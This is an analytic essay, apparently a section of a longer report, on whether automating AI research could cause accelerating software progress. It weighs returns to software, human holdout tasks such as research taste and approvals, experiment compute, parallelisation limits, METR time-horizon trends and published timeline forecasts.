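Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyse the fully automated case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

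In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 50% more papers than the last, each takes 75% as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite in the model after eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

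In general, whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to software, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year if the first doubling took a month.

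Forethought, the research group that published the analysis, estimates r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. The central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. For image recognition, the estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. These figures leave out some kinds of software progress, so Forethought raises its best guess for AI to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and may have needed them. So even full automation might not make acceleration self-sustaining.

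### Acceleration without full automation

Tadepalli shows that full automation might not be necessary either. The model behind the output ceiling also has a version in which research improves the AI systems. If A is the level of AI technology, two equations describe what better technology does:

share of tasks that people do = A^(−μ)

AI labour per chip = c × A^η

The numbers μ and η measure how quickly capability and efficiency improve as A grows, and c is a constant. If μ is 1, doubling A halves the share of tasks that people do. If η is 1, doubling A doubles the work each chip does on the automated tasks. The human share never reaches zero, however large A gets.

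A third equation gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. As in the other models, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling research less than doubles the rate of progress.

With people and chips fixed, acceleration is self-sustaining only if both of these conditions hold:

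λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition requires the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Without this growth, automating more tasks would only divide the same AI labour among more tasks. The second requires the limit that human tasks place on research output to rise fast enough. Dividing the left-hand side by the right-hand side gives the efficiency returns for the first condition and the capability returns for the second. Both have to exceed 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines whether progress speeds up. The efficiency returns are Forethought's r, applied to the cost of running AI researchers.

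The capability condition is easier to understand as a minimum rate for automating the holdout tasks. Each time total research doubles, the ceiling must more than double. The table shows how much of the remaining human work AI must take over for that to happen.

| σ | Human work that must go with each doubling of research |
|---|---|
| near 0 | more than 50% |
| 0.3 | more than 38% |
| 0.5 | more than 29% |
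| 0.61 | more than 24% |
| 0.83 | more than 11% |

So if the human share falls by more than half with each doubling, it falls fast enough at any σ. For example, it could go from 10% to 4% to 1.6%, and so on forever.

If the human share stopped falling, acceleration could not sustain itself, but research could still speed up greatly first. Suppose people permanently kept 1% of tasks and σ was 0.5. Research output could not exceed 10,000 times the all-human level, and ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would eventually slow down, possibly after an enormous speedup. Tadepalli's conditions describe only the long-run outcome.

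### From time horizons to the human share

Nobody has measured how fast the human share of AI research is shrinking, so Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons. The estimate assumes that a model can do every task up to the length of its horizon and none beyond it. It also needs the distribution of working hours across tasks of different lengths. Above a certain length, Tadepalli assumes that the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to

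T^(−k)

where a larger k, the tail index, means that less of the work is in very long tasks. Human completion times for METR's tasks give a k of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the human share by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, which removes about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did 10% of the work, they would do 4% after one doubling and 0.7% after three.

METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which could not keep growing if hardware were fixed. Software alone would double the horizon about every 285 days. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. With σ at 0.61, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. At the central value, doubling research raises the human ceiling about 11-fold, and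 a little more than twofold would be enough.

The efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency improves, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last column of the table shows the efficiency returns using each estimate alone.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns |
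|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open language models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Only the training improvements that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both conditions hold 49% of the time. Only the capability condition holds in 37% of simulations, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

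Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing σ would remove only 2%. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, but if each doubling of research removes about 60% of the remaining human work, the ceiling rises fast enough at almost any σ. With σ near 0 and the other inputs at their central values, the capability returns would still be about 1.35.

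The result therefore depends on the 60% figure, which is weakly supported. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks above one hour lowers k to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon removes only 30% of the remaining human work. The capability returns would then be 1.37 at σ = 0.61 and 0.77 at σ = 0.3. On METR's strictest count, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours, which means that much of the work left to automate is in tasks longer than any in the sample.

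METR also designed these tasks as a test, with clear goals and automatic scoring, so they may differ in length from tasks in a laboratory. Anthropic's automation index would be a better source because it weights real research work by staff time, but the company has published only totals.

### Holdouts that do not follow task length

Estimating the human share from time horizons also assumes that short tasks are easier for AI than long ones. This seems reasonable for coding but may not hold for research taste and goal-setting. A researcher can take ten minutes to reject a proposal and two weeks to build what it describes. Several models that do long technical work well did little better than chance on the short proposals in the TASTE benchmark.

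Suppose 5% of research hours go to choosing problems and approving decisions, and AI never takes over this work. Suppose also that people still do half of the other 95%, which AI is taking over at the rate Tadepalli estimates.

| Doublings of research | Share people still do | Human work removed by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | – |
| 1 | 23.6% | 55% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 48% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 36% |
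| 4 | 6.1% | 22% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 11% |

At σ = 0.61, each doubling must remove more than 24% of the remaining human work. The first three do so easily, so an observer would have little reason to expect the fourth to fall short. Once people do only the last 5% of tasks, research output can reach at most about 2,200 times the all-human level at σ = 0.61, or 72 times at σ = 0.3. If people could not move into these tasks from other work, the limit at σ = 0.3 would be 3.6 times the all-human level.

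This problem can arise even if AI eventually takes over the last 5%. In the long run, the slowest-shrinking group of tasks makes up nearly all the remaining human work, however small it was at first. At σ = 0.61, the capability condition would fail if AI took over 15% of that group with each doubling, but would hold if it took over 30%. To predict whether holdouts will stop an acceleration, researchers therefore need to know how fast AI is improving at the tasks where its progress is slowest. TasteVal provides some of this evidence for designing experiments, but no test provides it for choosing problems.

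Approving decisions also takes calendar time, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay between making an improvement and using it for further research. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next cycle, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the gains can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle. That limit is 1.5-fold a month with 30-day cycles and about 58-fold a month with three-day cycles. A three-day human decision in every cycle would therefore limit how fast progress accelerates, but would not necessarily prevent it from accelerating.

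Human review can also weaken the feedback itself. Burtsev multiplies the potential gain from better AI by the fraction that gets through evaluation and into the next system. Suppose each improvement could lead to 1.6 times as much improvement in the next cycle, and 80% of the gains get through. The product is 1.28, so improvements build on each other. If reviewers can't keep up and only half get through, the product is 0.8, and the effect of each improvement dies away.

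Tadepalli also assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so doing a task brilliantly counts the same as doing it adequately at a lower cost. This is reasonable for choosing experiments when the experiments are cheap to run, but not when each one requires a large training run.

The assumption can also make acceleration look less likely than it is. Under it, AI systems with better taste than any person would count only as cheaper researchers on that task. Tadepalli notes that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

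### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough, instead of where it leads in the long run. They represent AI progress as a loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research, and more research produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. (This is different from σ, the elasticity of substitution.) Acceleration is self-sustaining if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

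return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Suppose their product is 0.8. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, for a total of 5%. If the number of people and chips kept growing steadily, progress would eventually be five times as fast as without the loop, but it would not keep speeding up by itself. So a company could see a large speedup from AI without being close to an explosion.

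Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points across models. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point rise must roughly double research productivity, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

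The researchers estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show any benefit from AI in engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. The researchers also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

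The conclusion that the loop falls short is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One published estimate that Tadepalli lists puts the return to research for language models at 1.89, which would lower the threshold to about 8%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. Taken literally, Anthropic's October polls show the multiplier tripling again, to 12-fold. That growth would exceed the 15% threshold if the model in those polls was less than about eight points better than the one in the earlier survey. The polls are much too weak to establish that the loop has passed the threshold, but an average since early 2025 doesn't rule it out.

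Two of the economists involved, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They write that the evidence is not overwhelming for any one bottleneck and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their result is consistent with Tadepalli's. In the period they studied, people still provided much of the research effort, so better AI had a limited effect on the total. The same loop could become self-sustaining later if AI took over more of the work and the other elasticities did not fall.

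Human holdouts affect the middle elasticity, the effect of capability on research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a way to estimate it from spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the elasticity equals the share spent on inference compute multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects the value of better AI relative to more AI. To reach the 15% threshold, inference would need to take up at least half of research spending if that number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15.

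OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That increase doesn't show how large the share had become. If holdout tasks began to limit research, inference's share of a laboratory's budget could start to fall, as computing's share of US income did, and the laboratory would spend a growing share on work AI could not do.

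### Speedups that run out

AI may also speed up only some parts of model development. In another version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, total computing cost depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them.

Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 90 for the algorithm AI can improve and 10 for the one it can't. If AI makes its part ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 to 19, and overall efficiency rises more than fivefold. But AI's part now uses only 9 of the 19 units, or 47% of the compute, down from 90%. A further 1% improvement in that part therefore raises overall efficiency by about half as much as before. If the elasticities in the loop multiplied to 1.2 at the start, making the acceleration look self-sustaining, they would now multiply to about 0.6, and the acceleration would stall.

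Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely. A spurt can also end because the algorithm AI is improving reaches a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, where checking takes more. Research on new designs would then be the holdout, and the spurt would last until that work held back the rest of AI research.

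Progress might jump whenever AI learned to improve another algorithm and slow down in between, as in the apple-picking model. A single jump or slowdown would therefore be poor evidence for or against an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that the rest of the economy needs. For algorithmic progress to accelerate, only the narrow abilities have to feed back into research. AI could therefore become extremely good at optimising well-defined problems while improving much more slowly at messy work elsewhere.

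### Experiment compute

A shortage of experiment compute could hold back progress even if people had no research tasks left. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested for this in 2025 by estimating how easily AI companies can replace research compute with research labour as relative prices change. According to Tadepalli, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models.

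These estimates have opposite implications. If the elasticity is 2.58, a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments. If it is zero and the laboratory's chips can run 100 large experiments a year, it will run 100 whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a million. Adding researchers would not help, though better researchers could still choose more useful experiments.

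It is also unclear whether more efficient algorithms would do much to relieve the shortage. When efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models as capable as today's. But if useful experiments must be as large as the latest training runs, the laboratory can't run any more of them than before. Forethought gives reasons for optimism. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and some research, such as finding better prompts, needs little compute. AI researchers could also find design flaws before a run or stop it as soon as the result is clear.

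However, many past algorithmic improvements worked much better at large scale, which is why the last estimate in the table of efficiency gains is so low. If that continues, better algorithms will eventually be of little use without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work better at large scale because they always expected to have more compute. If their compute were fixed, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

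Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, apart from one adjustment to the range of inputs. If compute is counted alongside staff, research inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. The same progress would then have taken more effort, which lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. Returns that low would prevent self-sustaining acceleration even if the human share of research shrank as fast as the central estimate implies.

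### Working in parallel

Having many researchers and chips may not be enough to accelerate AI progress if the work can't be divided among them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it hired. Someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. Standard growth models allow for some duplicated effort, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

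Trammell sees two obstacles to accelerating AI research. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones to finish. If ten experiments each take a day and each depends on the one before, they take ten days however many chips are available. Researchers also have to coordinate, or many of them will do the same work. AI agents can share code and results immediately, but copies of one model tend to have the same biases. In Prime Intellect's tests, even different models found similar ideas.

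In Trammell's model, research is limited either by the supply of researchers or by the technology for dividing and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. If that technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured which is more likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

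### Telling these limits from a human holdout

A shortage of people, experiment compute or ways to work in parallel would make extra AI agents less useful. So if adding agents helps less than expected, human tasks are not necessarily the cause. A laboratory could identify the limit by increasing one input at a time. The table shows the results it should expect if only one limit applies.

| Change | Too few people for the holdouts | Too little experiment compute | Too little work in parallel |
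|---|---|---|---|
| Move qualified people to the human tasks | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Add chips for experiments | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain |
| Improve the tools for dividing and combining work | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |

Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar test, in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experiment compute, but they acknowledge that it would be expensive. Varying the AI labour instead of the human labour would be cheaper, but would not reveal a shortage of people. It would be cheaper still to have managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They should give separate estimates for people and AI agents, because a laboratory can have too few of one and too many of the other.

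Records of where work waits would also help show what is limiting research. People are the constraint if finished experiments wait days for someone to interpret them, and compute is the constraint if approved experiments wait for chips. If neither queue is long but agents keep repeating each other's work, the laboratory probably has a coordination problem.

Research taste is the hardest case, because choosing experiments poorly wastes compute, which looks like a shortage of chips. Either more chips or more people who choose well would help. To tell whether taste is part of the problem, a laboratory could give two groups the same chips and agents, and have experienced researchers choose the experiments in one group and AI choose them in the other. If the first group made much more progress, at least part of the apparent compute shortage would be due to a holdout task, choosing experiments,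 that people still do better than AI.

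## How long the last human tasks might last

A laboratory that knows which human task is holding it back still has to estimate whether people will be doing that task for months or decades. Estimates based on published trends and forecasts range from under a year to most of a decade, partly because the sources measure different things.

### Extending the trend in time horizons

Tadepalli's method of converting time horizons into shares of work can also produce a duration. In that model, the share of work people do is proportional to the horizon raised to the power −k, where k is the tail index. For the share to fall from 10% to 1%, the horizon therefore has to grow by a factor of

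10^(1/k)

With the central index of 1.31, the horizon would have to grow 5.8-fold, or about 2.5 doublings. METR's horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the fall would take about 11 months. With the lowest index in Tadepalli's range, 0.52, the horizon would have to grow 84-fold, or 6.4 doublings, which would take about 27 months.

The doubling time is uncertain too. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The doubling time for the same period was 109 days on its previous set of tasks, so changing the tasks made progress look faster. The table shows how long the fall from 10% to 1% would take on different trends.

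| Trend | Doubling time | Index 1.31 | Index 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 7 months | 19 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 11 months | 27 months |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 16 months | 41 months |
| Better software only | 285 days | 24 months | 60 months |

The last row applies if training runs stop getting larger. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for a milder reason. Reinforcement learning was a small part of training budgets, so companies could expand it quickly, but they will have less room to do so once it is a large part.

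Nobody knows when people's share of the work will reach 10%, so none of these figures gives a date. People also still do some of the work after 1%, since their share takes another 11 months to fall to 0.1%.

A more serious problem is that the calculation relies on horizons nobody can measure yet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If people did 10% of the work when the horizon was 16 hours, they would do 1% when it reached 93 hours, or more than 1,300 hours with the lower index. The starting point is also unclear. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would take 16 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top, longer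 than the 11 months the calculation gives.

### Tasks that are hard for other reasons

The calculation is based only on task length, but METR's own results show that other things also make a task hard. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third.

How long a task stays with humans also depends on how easily someone can check the result and whether the task needs a new idea. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts software tasks that are easy to check and need little originality in a separate category. It reports demonstrations in which AI completed very large, easy-to-check tasks.

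METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. If the horizon for choosing research problems were a hundred times shorter than the one for coding but grew as fast, it would take about 29 months to reach coding's current level. If a law requires executives to approve large training runs, people will keep doing that task however long the horizons get.

Ordinary work at AI companies also seems to be much harder for agents than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI published about their internal use of agents. Agents succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. (Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.) Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long as the Google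 figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

If both horizons doubled every 131 days, a 33-fold gap would put ordinary work about 22 months behind the tests. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Some of this gap comes from how METR measures length. It times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would shrink the gap to three- or fourfold. Researchers also probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, since METR finds that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR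 graph* adds that few of the tests punish mistakes and none involve working with other agents.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Requiring a higher success rate would delay automation but not necessarily slow the trend, because METR finds similar growth at 50% and 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% and, according to Naam, four hours at 80%. That difference is two doublings, or about nine months of progress. Even 99% might be too low for decisions where a single mistake could be disastrous, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a horizon at that level.

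### Forecasts with separate milestones

The AI Futures Project avoids some of these problems by forecasting coding and research separately. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the first milestone, an automated coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

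People could still be doing valuable work after both milestones. Suppose a company produces 100 units of research with people alone, 110 with AI alone and 300 with both. It would rather lose the people than the AI, so it has passed the second milestone. But losing the people would still reduce its output by nearly two thirds.

The time between the milestones depends on how much work separates them and how much AI speeds it up. According to a reader's comment on Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, put the work at about five years of ordinary human research and had AI speeding up research fivefold at the start and 25-fold at the end. If the speedup grew exponentially between those values, the work would take about six months. If it started at threefold, as the commenter expects, the work would take about eight months. If it never rose above 1.7-fold,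 the work would take almost three years.

More recent forecasts imply a similarly short gap. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Those dates are about half a year apart. However, they come from different updates, and the difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the expected gap.

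The second milestone, a superhuman researcher, is now expected earlier than April's date for the first, an automated coder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. If no automated coder existed when the update came out, the two milestones would be less than 14 months apart. Eli Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027, as thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

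People discussing these forecasts still see research taste as the main limiting factor. The biggest reason the forecasts changed was METR's report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the new dates could easily be wrong. Infobae reports that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Infobae also reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

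The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain much of it. Both could be right if the extra inputs were mostly staff or data, but then AI would have contributed less than METR thinks.

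The forecasts have also moved a long way in both directions. *AI 2027* originally had its milestones in or around 2027. In December 2025, the group's revised model put an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Eleven months later, the forecasters were back to 2027. (The December dates came from the model, while the November ones are the forecasters' overall judgement, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

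Some of this instability comes from the choice of what to extrapolate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the productivity gain AI gives programmers, which is the speedup minus one. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as productive and the gain doubles every six months, they will be twice as productive after six months, three times after a year and five times after 18 months. This measure is closer to actual work, but it depends on knowing the current speedup, and estimates of that differ. Those from Anthropic staff have been far higher than METR's estimate for the company as a whole.

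### Targets and sceptics

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the autumn of 2025, it set an earlier target of an automated research intern by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI says it met that target on time, which is some reason to take the next one seriously, although the company defined the target and judged the result itself.

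Even if OpenAI has an automated researcher by March 2028, people there could still choose the goals and approve the results. The company also expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, which could hold back progress.

thezvi expects a somewhat slower pace than the AI Futures Project, putting the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If nobody slows AI down, thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

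Interconnects raised a more fundamental objection in 2025. It argued that the systems furthest ahead of people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in closed worlds with clear rules, whereas AI research depends on exploring data, building intuitions and sometimes committing to a large training run on a hunch. In its view, agents that optimise a narrow score would improve models a bit, but would not come up with the kind of idea that led to GPT-3. It therefore expected people and AI to keep working closely together for at least a few years, without an obvious acceleration.

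The prediction about acceleration looks weaker after METR's report, but the one about people and AI working together has held up so far, at least at Anthropic. The objection also concerns research taste, which the AI Futures Project expects AI to learn last. METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, which provides little evidence about taste.

### People and chess engines

In chess, people remained useful for a while after computers overtook them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. The following year, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, a "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs with ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. So people could apparently still add something to a computer's play eight years after Deep Blue's victory.

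It is much harder to say when this advantage ended, because the best human-computer teams rarely played the best programs under equal conditions as the programs grew stronger. Many correspondence chess events allow computer help, but their results do not settle the question. Most games between top players now end in draws, as we would expect whether the people were contributing a little or nothing.

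Part of the 2005 winners' skill was running several programs and deciding which one to trust in a given position. This was a real contribution, but a better program could take it over. A single tournament is also not enough to tell how much of the result was due to luck or preparation.

I would not use the eight years as a forecast for AI research. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so programs could improve without anyone deciding what counted as good play. That suggests choosing research goals could remain a human task for longer. But AI companies are spending far more on automating research than anyone spent on chess, which could shorten the period. Chess is more useful as evidence that people can lose to a machine and still improve its results, so AI beating researchers in a direct comparison would not show that the researchers' work had become useless.

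### Sudden or gradual automation

How long people keep a task also depends on how suddenly AI becomes able to do it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two possibilities. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves more slowly, and on short and long tasks together.

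One study tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of work, drawn from more than 6,000 tasks in the O\*NET database. People with experience in the job rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use it without edits. The models reached this standard 60% of the time.

The success rate fell only slightly with task length, from 60% to about 53% for a task ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's earlier data, the slope was four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower the rate from 60% to about 34%. The new results therefore look like a rising tide rather than the crashing wave that METR's data suggest.

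The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If this trend continues, models would meet the minimum standard on most tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. They might achieve near-perfect results at the quality of an average worker by 2035. Mertens and colleagues consider these projections fast because growth in computing power may slow.

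On their trend, reducing the failure rate on a task from 10% to 1% would take between six and seven years. The 11 months from the horizon calculation measure something different, because Tadepalli counts a task as automated once it is within the 50% horizon, even though a model fails about half the time at tasks of that length. The 11 months therefore leave out most of the work of making AI reliable.

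If the rising tide also applies to research, the last human work may be handling AI's occasional failures across many tasks. Suppose AI fails at 3% of these tasks. People will have little left to do if they can tell which ones it failed at. Otherwise they may have to check all the results, and checking could remain a holdout long after AI has become good at producing the work.

The curve may not be as flat for research. METR's tests consist largely of research and software tasks with definite answers, whereas Mertens and colleagues cover nearly every kind of office work. Mertens and colleagues also put all the necessary information in the prompt and limited answers to 700 words. A rater could easily miss a flaw in a short, well-written answer to a problem that normally takes a week, which would make long tasks look easier than they are. The data also stop in 2025, before the models that now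 do much of the work at AI companies.

Even gradual improvement can lead to sudden automation. Suppose a laboratory will let agents restart crashed training runs without approval only when they make the right decision 95% of the time. On the trend Mertens and colleagues found, agents would take about two years to get from 90% to 95%, and people would approve every restart during that time. The laboratory could then drop the approval requirement in a day. To an outsider who saw only whether people or agents did the work, this would look like a crashing wave.

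### New tasks for people

New human tasks may also appear while AI takes over the old ones. At Anthropic, for example, the spread of agents created the job of supervising them. If this keeps happening, people could always have some research work, even if AI soon takes over each task.

At the central rate in the horizon calculation, AI takes over about 19% of the remaining human work each month. If new human tasks equal to 0.5% of all research also appeared each month, people's share would level off at about 2.5% instead of falling towards zero. With the lower tail index, AI takes over about 8% a month, and the share would level off at about 6%. A series of short-lived holdouts can therefore limit research as much as one permanent holdout of the same size.

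How long each new task lasts depends on why people do it. Mertens and colleagues think workers will find it difficult to escape automation by moving to other text-based tasks, because AI is improving at nearly all of them. If people do a new task only because AI can't do it yet, the task might therefore last a few months. Anthropic has already automated most of the supervision of its agents. But if a new safety rule requires a person to approve something, that task will last as long as the rule.
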